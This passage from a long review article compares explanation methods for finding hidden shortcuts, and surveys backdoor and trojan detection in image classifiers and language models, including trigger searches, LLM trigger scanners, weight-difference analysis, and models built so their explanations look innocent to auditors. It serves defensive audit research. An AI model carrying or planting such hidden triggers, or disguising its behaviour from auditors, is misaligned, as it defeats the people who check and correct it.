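| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.76, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.66, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.63, 0.81 |

When the image contained the tag, the maps marked it, especially those from guided backpropagation, but they also marked it for models that ignored it. In the dog task, the plain gradient resembled the ideal map slightly more for a normal model (0.76) than for a spurious one (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned little about whether the model relied on it.

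Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag, but the values clearly support this only for guided backpropagation. For the other three methods, they run from 0.32 to 0.42, which is roughly weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the two models' maps of an untagged image looked rather different. That difference might have alerted someone who had both models, but in practice the engineer has only one model and no normal model to compare it with. The difference might also mean nothing, because two normal models could differ just as much, and the paper's tables don't include that comparison.

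The blur was harder to detect. Even with blurred images, the similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and tasks. (A separate table in the appendix gives values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what looks like the same comparison on hands, and the paper doesn't explain the conflict.)

### Why a map of an untagged image cannot name the tag

An attribution map can't mark a tag that isn't in the input. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the difference between that pixel and a baseline, and Adebayo and colleagues used a baseline of the lowest possible values, usually an all-black image. A black corner therefore scores exactly zero, however strongly the model would respond to a tag there. The plain gradient can be non-zero in an empty corner, since brightening those pixels may change the output. At best, this shows the engineer where to look, but not what letters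 the tag contains.

A characteristic explanation of the whole class may do better, depending on which images it summarizes. If every training image in one class has the tag and no other image does, a list of the class's shared features would include the tag. The shortest discriminative rule might well include it too, since the tag alone separates the class perfectly. Short rules are therefore more likely to include the tag when it is a planted shortcut than in the earlier example, where a lesion made it redundant.

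If the engineer has only untagged images, though, a list of what those images share will omit the tag, just as an attribution map would. A synthesised image could still show the tag, because the optimisation that produces it can add whatever raises the class score. Adebayo and colleagues did not test class-level lists or synthesised images.

A list drawn from tagged images could still wrongly suggest that a model uses the tag. Once someone has thought of the tag, calculating the spurious score would show within minutes whether the model uses it, so a long list could be worth having even if some items are irrelevant.

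### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation vectors, using a classifier's weights as the direction of each concept rather than the patterns that Pahde and colleagues later proposed. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and certain finger joints. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes as a concept, the test detected the model's reliance on it, but it did not detect reliance on the blur even when blur was a concept. The test gave fewer false alarms than the attribution maps did.

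When they tested only the six anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. Relying on a tag did not noticeably change how the model responded to wrists. They then tried ACE, which finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in its own segment in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

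The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test image, the rankings from spurious models had more tagged training images near the top, which is a useful clue if one starts from a tagged image. But the rankings from spurious models also scored higher on a common quality measure, the share of top images from the same class as the test image.

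### The study of 200 people

In the same paper, 200 people judged classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. Here are the median ratings:

| Shown to participants | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
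|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been told about the signals, the median rating for spurious models was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations. Adebayo and colleagues mark these lower ratings as statistically significant but don't count them as rejection, presumably because 3 is the middle of the scale. The median fell to 2 only among people who knew about the signals and saw concept activation scores.

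Their reading is reasonable if the question is whether people would block the model, but a bit harsh if it is whether explanations helped at all. People who had not been told rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one when they saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores, and in an audit that much doubt could be enough to prompt a closer look. The influential images didn't help even that much, because they lowered the normal model's rating to 3 as well. The medians are also fairly coarse, and informed people who saw only predictions rated the spurious model *higher* than the normal one, so a difference of one point is weak evidence.

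### The reply: Explainer Divergence Scores

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticize how Adebayo and colleagues measured success. They made artificial "explainers" of known quality and scored them with the same measures. On the known-signal measure, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 and a heatmap of random noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, the two scored 0.991 and 0.996. Because these similarity scores barely differ between a perfect explanation and noise, they are weak evidence about real explanations. Each kind of explanation also had its own measure, so the scores of heatmaps and concepts were not comparable.

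Their alternative is to ask whether a machine can tell spurious models from clean ones by their explanations alone:

1. Train 100 models with a planted artefact and 100 without it, each from a different random start.
2. Take 70 of each, generate explanations of their predictions, and train a classifier to tell which explanations came from spurious models.
3. Test this classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 of each, on new images.

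The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means it does no better than guessing. Because the classifier is tested on models it wasn't trained on, it can't succeed just because any two networks differ. The cause-for-concern values, however, may reflect only such differences.

Cardozo and colleagues used two sets of simple synthetic images, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three artefacts: a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. The explanations were integrated gradients, influential training images, and concepts extracted from the network's activations. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for the square. The "hard" columns include only images that lacked the square and came from classes unrelated to it.

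| Explanation | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hard | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 80 | 59 | 100 | 100 |
| Influential images | 89 | 86 | 68 | 62 |
| Extracted concepts | 72 | 58 | 60 | 56 |

On 3dshapes, a heatmap of an image with no square in it was always enough to identify a model that relied on squares. Noise gave nearly the same result, at 98% for the hard images. Cardozo and colleagues say a person looking at these heatmaps would see no obvious sign of the problem.

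Explanations of untagged images therefore do contain some information about an unknown shortcut, which changes what one can conclude from the 2022 study. But the classifier was trained on explanations of 70 models with exactly the same artefact, which no auditor would have. It also outputs only "spurious" or "clean", so an auditor would still need to find out that the problem is a square before acting on the result.

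### Where gradients point

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) suggest a plausible mechanism for this hidden information in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*. They built images by stacking two blocks, one with a handwritten 0 or 1 that determined the class and one with a fixed pattern unrelated to the class. The digit was at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions, so they relied on the digit. However, the gradient highlighted both blocks.

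When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradient highlighted only the digit. They call it *feature leakage* when the gradient for one image also marks places where the deciding feature appears in other images.

They prove a version of this for a very wide network with one hidden layer. In the simplest case, an input is ten numbers. One of the first five is the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The trained network's gradient has the same size at each of the first five positions and is zero at the last five. The gradient therefore separates features that matter for the task from those that never do, but it doesn't show which feature determined the network's output for a particular input.

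Leakage is an error when explaining a single decision, but it could be useful to an auditor, because the gradient of an untagged image might be higher in the corner where tags usually sit. In that respect, a leaky gradient partly explains the whole dataset, though it gives only a location. Shah and colleagues didn't test this use, and they studied plain gradients, whereas Cardozo and colleagues used integrated gradients in their experiments.

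They also tested gradients on ordinary photographs. For each image, they kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, trained a new network on what was left, and measured its accuracy. They then repeated this with the smallest-gradient pixels. If large gradients mark the pixels that matter, the first network should be more accurate. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was less accurate whenever they kept less than 40% of the pixels. Gradients from networks trained to withstand small malicious changes to their inputs passed the test reasonably well, and in the block images they marked only the digit. So some of the problems with attribution maps may come from how people train the models rather than from the maps. However, a retrained network may use different pixels from the original, so the photograph results are weaker evidence than the block-image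 results.

### Shortcuts made of words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in text. Real ones are common enough: they cite work showing that models trained on film reviews largely ignore the review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". They inserted artificial words that never occur in the original data and made them determine the label in three ways:

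- A single word gives the label.
- A word gives the label only if a certain second word is also present.
- Two words give the label by their order.

The altered examples enlarged each dataset by 20%. Models trained on this mixture got at least 99.7% of purely artificial test examples right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, so the shortcut was necessary and sufficient for that performance. The researchers then measured what share of the shortcut's words each attribution method ranked at the top. The table gives this precision for long film reviews, using a good setting for each method. BERT is a transformer from 2018, and an LSTM is an older network that reads text word by word.

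| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: in context | LSTM: order | BERT: one word | BERT: in context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The length of the gradient worked best for BERT, although some researchers had dismissed it as too crude because it has no sign. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduced the precision on these reviews to about 0.4. With averaging, a reader would have had to go through 43 to 74 words of the ranking, on average, to find the whole shortcut in a dataset of toxic comments.

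These results are better than those for images, but the task was easier because every test input contained the shortcut, as in the known-signal case. Bastings and colleagues didn't measure false alarms on models that ignore the words. Even with perfect precision, the auditor sees two highlighted words but not the rule connecting them. Bastings and colleagues doubt that a person could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights. A class-level summary seems better suited to finding such a rule, since a pattern in word order is visible only across many examples.

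### Benchmarks of unknown shortcuts

More recent work tries to name shortcuts for a whole class. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) used attributions to find and cut out the stretches of sound that mattered most to a classifier. They had six audio-language models describe these clips, and had a language model pick out concepts that recurred within a class and were absent from the others. They kept a concept if at least three of the six models agreed on it. The resulting description is characteristic because its concepts must recur within the class, and discriminative because it leaves out concepts common to several classes.

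The researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with a second sound. To see whether a classifier had learned the shortcut, they compared its recall (averaged over target and non-target clips) with and without the second sound.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter, applause |
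| Car and male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird and wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog and clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The method named three of the four learned shortcuts and came close on the fourth, wind. The dog classifier is the most informative case for judging whether the lists reflect what a classifier relies on. Its training clips contained clocks, but the classifier didn't rely on them and no clock appeared in its list. A list that only described the clips could easily have included one, though this is a single control. The lists for classifiers trained without the accompanying sounds don't include laughter or speech, but those clips contained neither. One such list, for applause, included "beep", "explosion" and "crowd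 noise". Bolaños and colleagues attribute "explosion" to a misheard burst of clapping. They found that 21 of the 30 applause clips had labels related to crowds, but nobody tested whether the classifier relied on the crowd.

An agent can also propose a shortcut and test it. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 image models with 18 types of planted reliance. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for an attribute, and lowers the object's score if the attribute is missing. A bird detector, for instance, might respond fully only to birds on a beach. The agent, a language model, forms hypotheses and tests them by generating and editing images and observing the scores. It then checks its conclusion on new images of the object with and without the suspected attribute. If the scores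 for the two groups are too close, it starts again, usually stopping after two to four rounds.

The contrast class here is other images of the *same* object, so an explanation for a bird image, for example, must go beyond the features that all birds share. Li and colleagues report that agents that checked their conclusions repeatedly did clearly better than agents that stopped at their first conclusion. On real models, the agent found that CLIP, a widely used image model, recognises teachers partly by the classroom, and that a pedestrian detector relies on crosswalks.

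For text, *UNMASK* adds editing to the statistical screening described earlier. A language model proposes patterns as small programs, without seeing the labels, and another model rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning. Ten patterns passed the screening in a task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a better-trained relative, on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10. For sentiment, 13 patterns had strong associations and enough examples to test, and BERT relied on none. The edits sometimes removed several patterns together, so the measured effect of each is an upper limit. The method also can't find shortcuts that can't be written as simple programs, such as a writing style.

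*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) instead uses a model's weights to name spurious correlations, without needing examples in which the correlations fail. This would avoid the problem of the missing tagged image, at least for concepts the method can put into words.

No published experiment seems to have compared how often auditors of the same models find an unknown shortcut using class-level or generated explanations and how often they find one using attributions. *Diffexplainer* (2024) comes close for generated explanations. It generates images that represent a class and tests them on 90 ImageNet classes, for which people had marked between zero and five of the top five features as spurious, but it compares them with images synthesised by an older method rather than with attributions.

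Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways of repairing image classifiers when data are scarce and the shortcut is very strong. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which generates altered images that change the prediction and adds them to the training data. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) had already reported that this method outperforms competing methods on five datasets without prior knowledge of the shortcut. Several of the other methods require knowing which training images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender identified these images with SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the shortcut. These results favour generated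 images over attributions, but the study measured the accuracy of the repaired models rather than whether anyone could name the shortcut.

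## Experiments with triggers and features hidden on purpose

The planted shortcuts in those experiments were common in the training data, so anyone with the data could have found them by counting. Someone who hides a feature can choose one that ordinary inputs never contain. Security researchers call the result a backdoor or trojan. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker in the corner of a photograph, which switches the output to one the attacker chose.

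Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with a backdoor triggered by a small white square. Its accuracy on clean digits was 98.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network without the backdoor. When they added the square, the network assigned 99.9% of the images to the digit chosen by the attacker.

No explanation of the clean digits can contain the square, just as no explanation of ordinary X-rays can contain the trigger that never occurs in them. An auditor therefore has to search for inputs that nobody has supplied.

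### Searching for the smallest trigger

Wang and colleagues rely on the fact that a trigger is a shortcut into one class from all the others. Their search has three steps:

1. Pick a class and look for a single change that moves clean images from every other class into it. The change consists of a pattern of colours and a mask, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel. The new pixel is (1 − *m*) × old pixel + *m* × pattern, with *m* between 0 and 1.
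2. Make the change as small as possible. The search minimises the classification error plus λ times the sum of the mask, and adjusts λ so that more than 99% of the images still end up in the chosen class.
3. Repeat this for every class and flag any class whose smallest change is unusually small.

They measure how unusual each size is with an anomaly index, which is the size's distance from the median size divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. They flag small sizes whose index is above 2. Suppose a model has seven classes and the smallest changes have sizes 20, 85, 90, 100, 105, 110 and 125. The median size is 100 and the median distance from it is 10, so the first class has an index of 80/14.8 = 5.4 and no other class reaches 2.

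The result is a discriminative explanation whose contrast class is all the other classes together. It is also direct evidence of what the model relies on, because it comes from changing the inputs and observing the output.

All six infected models that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and all the clean versions stayed below 2. Within the infected models, the search wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 people in one face-recognition model and one person in another. The table compares the sizes of the original triggers with those the search found.

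| Model | Original trigger | Trigger found |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark | 3,598 | 574 |

The triggers it found worked at least as well as the originals, but the search drops any pixels it doesn't need, just as a short rule drops redundant features. In the last two models, the trigger it found was also in a different place and looked nothing like the original. (The attackers in those two cases had designed the trigger around particular neurons, which made the network respond to a wider range of patterns.)

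This matters if the auditor wants to repair the model. Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the neurons in the model with the square trigger, starting with those that responded most to the trigger they had found. That trigger's success rate fell to 10%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87% of the time. Retraining the model instead on correctly labeled images that carried the found trigger cut the original's success rate to 4%.

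Several kinds of trigger strain the search:

- **Large triggers.** In the traffic-sign model, the infected class no longer stood out once the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image.
- **Triggers for many classes.** If two more of the seven classes above were infected, with sizes 30 and 35 instead of 85 and 90, the median distance would rise to 25. Only the smallest of the three would still have an index above 2.
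- **Several triggers for one class.** The search finds one at a time. With nine triggers for one traffic sign, Wang and colleagues needed three rounds of searching and repair.
- **Triggers that work only on some classes.** The search then has to examine every pair of classes, because no small change moves *all* images.

Triggers that alter the style of a whole image are even harder to find. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that existing searches assume a fixed pattern in the pixels and so miss style changes. But *InverTune* (2025), a defence for models that link images with text, reports that a mask and a pattern can reconstruct some changes to the whole image.

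### Synthesising an image of the class

The other approach is to synthesise an image that maximises the model's score for a class, such as "bullfrog". This is closer to a characteristic explanation. If a smiley face raises the bullfrog score, it could appear in the synthesised image, just as the hospital tag could appear even though it is missing from the auditor's images. But the smiley face competes with green skin and bulging eyes, which also raise the score.

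In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether such images help people find triggers. They planted 12 trojans in one network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The trojans lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
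| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley face: "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | Elephant skin: "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object naturally in the scene | Fork: "cicada" | 31–43% |

They first tested 16 attribution methods on an easier task, using images that already contained the patches. Most methods struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently did better.

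They then compared nine methods that create or select images without needing any example of the trigger:

- TABOR, a descendant of *Neural Cleanse* with extra penalties on the reconstructed trigger.
- Four versions of feature visualisation. Two maximise the score of the target class and two maximise neurons inside the network that contribute to it. For each, one version builds the image from waves (a Fourier representation) and one uses a small pattern-generating network.
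- Adversarial patches, which the method optimises so that pasting them into other images produces the target class.
- Two methods that make such patches with an image generator, so that they look more like real objects.
- SNAFUE, which looks through 265,457 natural image patches for ones that affect the network in the same way as the generated patches.

A thousand people took part, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the output of all nine. For each trigger, they looked at ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. The generator-based patches, SNAFUE and one version of target-class visualisation did best on average, while TABOR and the Fourier visualisations did worst. Showing people all nine methods together gave the highest score, though not by a statistically significant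 margin. No method reliably revealed the style triggers.

How a method builds its image seems to matter more than whether the explanation is characteristic or discriminative. Visualising the class, which is characteristic, beat the descendant of the smallest-trigger search, but the Fourier version of the same visualisation was among the worst methods. The generator-based patches, which are discriminative because they have to change the class of *other* images, were among the best.

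The test also measured whether people could recognise a trigger, which isn't the only thing an auditor needs. TABOR's images looked like noise, but a noisy pattern that makes the model classify every image as "bullfrog" would still show that something is wrong with that class. *Neural Cleanse* flags classes on this basis, without requiring anyone to recognise the trigger.

In other respects, the test was easier than an audit. The methods started from the right target class, whereas an auditor would have 1,000 classes to examine. The test also provided a list of eight options, which an auditor would not have. Casper and colleagues suspect that the options made some methods look better than they were, because even a useless image can happen to resemble the right answer more than the wrong ones.

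### Subtracting what is normal for the class

The same network contained four more triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), which the researchers kept secret for a public competition. Entrants could use any method to identify them. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the guesses from five entries.

| Entry | Method | Triggers guessed |
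|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | SNAFUE | 1 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Varied images that express the class | 3 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Synthesised trigger, with a penalty for resembling the class | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | Named concepts, compared with a clean model | 4 of 4 |
| Yun and colleagues | Generated patches, with a similar penalty and a comparison with a clean model | 4 of 4 |

Yun and colleagues also beat the earlier record of 49% on the original 12 triggers, although the style triggers remained elusive.

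The potted plant made the network output "punching bag", but Nguyen wrongly guessed that the trigger was boxing gloves, which one would expect to see near a punching bag. Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the class score tended to hide subtle features, such as triggers, behind the class's stronger natural features. They changed the objective to reduce this, but it still happened. A characteristic explanation can therefore obscure a trigger in practice, even though it can include the trigger in principle.

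Both entries that found all four triggers compared the suspect network with a clean one. Nicolson, for example, measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of named concepts and ranked the concepts by the difference. This changes the contrast class from other kinds of object to the same class in another model. The explanation then leaves out water and green skin, because both models associate them with bullfrogs. Four triggers are too few to rank the entries with confidence, but most of the recent work on language models also uses this kind of comparison.

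### Triggers made of words

Text makes the search harder because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed gradually. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that each position has about 30,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words), so a trigger of three tokens has about 27 trillion candidates. Their search starts with promising single tokens and adds others one at a time. It also avoids candidates that resemble clean examples of the target class, for the same reason that Moore and colleagues penalised resemblance.

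*CSO-LLM* (2026), a later search method in this family, recovers triggers of several tokens far better than older methods. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies it to models with up to 12 billion parameters. For the trigger "Tell me seriously", CSO-LLM scored 24 to 30 out of 30, depending on the model and the data, compared with 7 to 19 for the baseline. Both methods always found the single word "seriously".

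Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary. They found that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned training examples, so their scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different settings.
2. Collect the strings that recur in this text.
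3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts, and score it by how much it changes the likely output, how predictable the output becomes, and how little attention the model pays from the prompt back to the string.
4. Generate full responses with the ten best candidates and check whether the behaviour changes.

The first two steps are characteristic, since they collect what is frequent in the model's own output. The last two test whether the model relies on what they collected. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile phrase and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code, but in that test the last step counted security flaws, so an auditor who hadn't thought of insecure code would need another measure.

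Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the hidden behaviour. The full trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but a single bar worked in one small model. An auditor can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact phrase. However, the scanner mainly covers fixed phrases, not triggers that depend on context.

Triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", need a different approach. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover them from a model's internal features when the auditor already knows the bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, assume less knowledge and have a more modest aim. They train a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activations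 on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The clean model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its response to the trigger, so the two models diverge on prompts near the trigger.

In one test, the suspect model misbehaved when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of prompts, the one about Harry Potter showed the greatest divergence, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the behaviour. The method therefore identifies a topic related to the trigger, which a person then has to explore. An arbitrary string such as a password has no related topic to identify. The researchers had also chosen a few of the 518 groups by hand to be close to the triggers.

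Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token, and ranks the tokens. This ranking alone fails because all fine-tuning changes similar things. The rankings for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, though an attacker who knows about it can defeat it.

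The ranking shows association rather than reliance. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models that switch language when a prompt contains a trigger. Some internal features distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but they don't necessarily control the switch.

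### Explanations from the developer and access to the model

An auditor who only receives explanations from the developer can't run any of these searches. The auditor can check a trigger named in an explanation by adding it to a few inputs, but has nothing to check if no trigger is named. A trigger may be missing even from accurate explanations by an honest developer, since a supplier of data or of an earlier version of the model could have planted it without the developer's knowledge.

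A developer with a stake in the audit's result also chooses which inputs to explain and, for a discriminative explanation, which contrast class to use. The auditor should at least make those choices instead. A determined developer could still mislead the auditor, because researchers have built models whose explanations, both attributions and synthesised images, look innocent.

The training data would help more than further explanations, provided the data are complete. Casper, Li and colleagues altered one in 3,000 training images to plant a patch. If that rate applies to each patch, a random sample of 1,000 images has a 28% chance of containing a given patch. But the images with the smiley-face patch are all labelled "bullfrog", and with 1,000 classes of equal size they would make up a quarter of that class. A characteristic description of the training images in the class would therefore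 include the smiley face, which would be missing from a description of the clean images that the model calls bullfrogs.

An auditor with access to the model can run several searches and test every candidate on new inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US government research programme, stresses the need for redundant defences, and results on the image benchmark also supported combining methods. Each candidate needs to be tested on enough inputs, because natural triggers don't always work. The secret chair trigger succeeded only 17.6% of the time, so ten photographs with a chair would all get normal outputs about 14% of the time. With 30 photographs, the chance falls to 0.3%.

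The comparisons also depend on the reference model being clean. If it comes from the same developer as the suspect model, both may contain the trigger, and subtracting one from the other would hide it. A public model from an independent source is safer, even if it matches the suspect less closely.

Khilar notes that, for some kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor could detect, even with access to the weights. The proofs rely on standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, and they don't cover attackers who plant the trigger by training on poisoned data. According to one recent argument, an auditor can use the weights to reconstruct any trigger a model can learn from such training.

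## Studies of people: what auditors conclude from short and long explanations

An audit ends with a person reading an explanation and deciding whether something is wrong with the model. That person may overlook the hospital tag in a list that includes it, or be satisfied with a list that omits it. Psychologists studied how people learn typical and distinguishing features long before anyone audited a neural network. In later experiments, people judged rules, heatmaps and examples from trained models, but only some of these experiments measured whether anyone found a flaw.

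### How people learn typical and diagnostic features

Everyday categories have very few features that all their members share. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 students to list the attributes of everyday things, with 90 seconds for each. The things came from six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, with 20 in each category. In four categories only one attribute applied to all 20 members, and in the other two none did. Even these shared attributes could be poor definitions, because things outside the category could have them too. For example, people eat every kind of fruit, but they also eat bread.

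Rosch and Mervis then scored each thing for its family resemblance to the rest of its category. An attribute that 15 of the 20 vehicles had was worth 15 points, and a vehicle's score was the sum of the points for its attributes. Things with higher scores tended to be those that people had rated more typical, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. People's idea of a typical member therefore seems to follow what is common in the class, even when no attribute is shared by every member. A characteristic explanation also follows what is common in the class.

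The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. People who heard about the results still insisted that members of a category must share many attributes, probably because they were thinking of the most typical ones. An auditor who looks only at the most typical images of a class could make the same mistake and miss a shortcut that the model uses for unusual images.

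Typical members were also the ones that people least readily put in other categories. In daily life, then, being typical of a class and being distinct from others usually go together, and readers may not be used to separating the two. In a model's class, a feature can have one property without the other, as adulthood does in the invented X-ray data.

What people learn about a category also depends on their task. Yamauchi and Markman (1998), in *Category Learning by Inference and Classification*, compared people who saw an item and predicted its category with people who knew the category and predicted a missing feature. The first task matches the discriminative direction of a rule, and the second matches the characteristic direction. Yamauchi and Markman concluded that each task requires its own strategy, and that people form categories to suit that strategy.

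The difference can be large. *The use of exemplar information in classification-based and inference-based category learning* (1996) reports an earlier pair of experiments. When each feature always looked the same, 7 of 24 classification learners failed to learn the categories in time. When the researchers drew each feature in several ways, so that no two items were identical, 23 of 24 failed. More than 85% of the people who predicted features, or did both tasks, succeeded whether or not the drawings varied.

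Chin-Parker and Ross (2002), in *Diagnosticity in Category Learning by Classification and Inference*, tested more directly which features people pick up. Their imaginary bugs had five features, each with two versions. A perfectly typical "Deeger" was 11111 and a perfectly typical "Lokad" was 00011. The last two features were therefore typical of both kinds, and only the first three were diagnostic, meaning they helped tell the kinds apart. Every bug in the training set differed from the typical one of its kind in one feature.

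In the first experiment, people judged which of two Deeger bugs was more typical. Both bugs had four of the five typical features, but one had all three diagnostic features and the other had only two. People who had learned by classifying chose the bug with more diagnostic features 79% of the time. People who had learned by predicting features chose it 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

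In the second experiment, people rated single bugs from 1 ("not at all typical") to 7 ("very typical"). The table gives the average ratings for bugs that had all three diagnostic features.

| Typical features shared by both kinds of bug | Classification learners | Feature-prediction learners |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 5.92 | 6.06 |
| One present | 5.98 | 5.24 |
| Neither present | 5.88 | 4.63 |

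The classification learners ignored the features that didn't help them classify. The other group used both kinds of feature, though diagnostic ones affected their ratings less than the classification learners'. Chin-Parker and Ross warn that having only two categories to learn may have encouraged people to compare them. They compared the two kinds of learner again in a journal article, *Diagnosticity and prototypicality in category learning* (2004).

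The classification learners ignored features that, like adulthood in the X-ray data, are common in both classes. None of the bugs had a feature like the hospital tag, which does distinguish the diseased class and is redundant only when the lesion is present. Each of the three diagnostic features indicated the correct category 80% of the time, so learners had a reason to attend to all of them. The experiments therefore don't show that someone who learns by classifying would overlook the tag. Chin-Parker and Ross mention another of their experiments that is closer to this case, in which classification learners failed to notice which features tend to occur together within a category.

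An auditor who tries to predict a model's output from an image is learning by classification. One could instead cover part of an image and ask the auditor, "The model called this X-ray diseased, so what is probably in the corner?" This might be an easy way to make people notice a tag, but its success would depend on which features they had to predict. *More than one kind of inference* (Sweller and Hayes, 2010) found that people who had to predict only typical features focused on those, while people who also had to predict atypical features learned both. An auditor looking for a rare shortcut would presumably need to practice predicting atypical features too.

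### Whether people prefer longer rules

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim tested whether people find long rules more plausible than short ones. They made 158 pairs, each with a short rule and a long rule that were about equally general. Online workers said which rule was more plausible, on a five-step scale from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. The instructions defined "plausible" with phrases such as "seeming reasonable or probable", and the workers did not have to check whether the rules were true.

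The table gives Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation, between the difference in length and the preference. Tau is positive if people tended to prefer the longer rule and zero if length made no difference.

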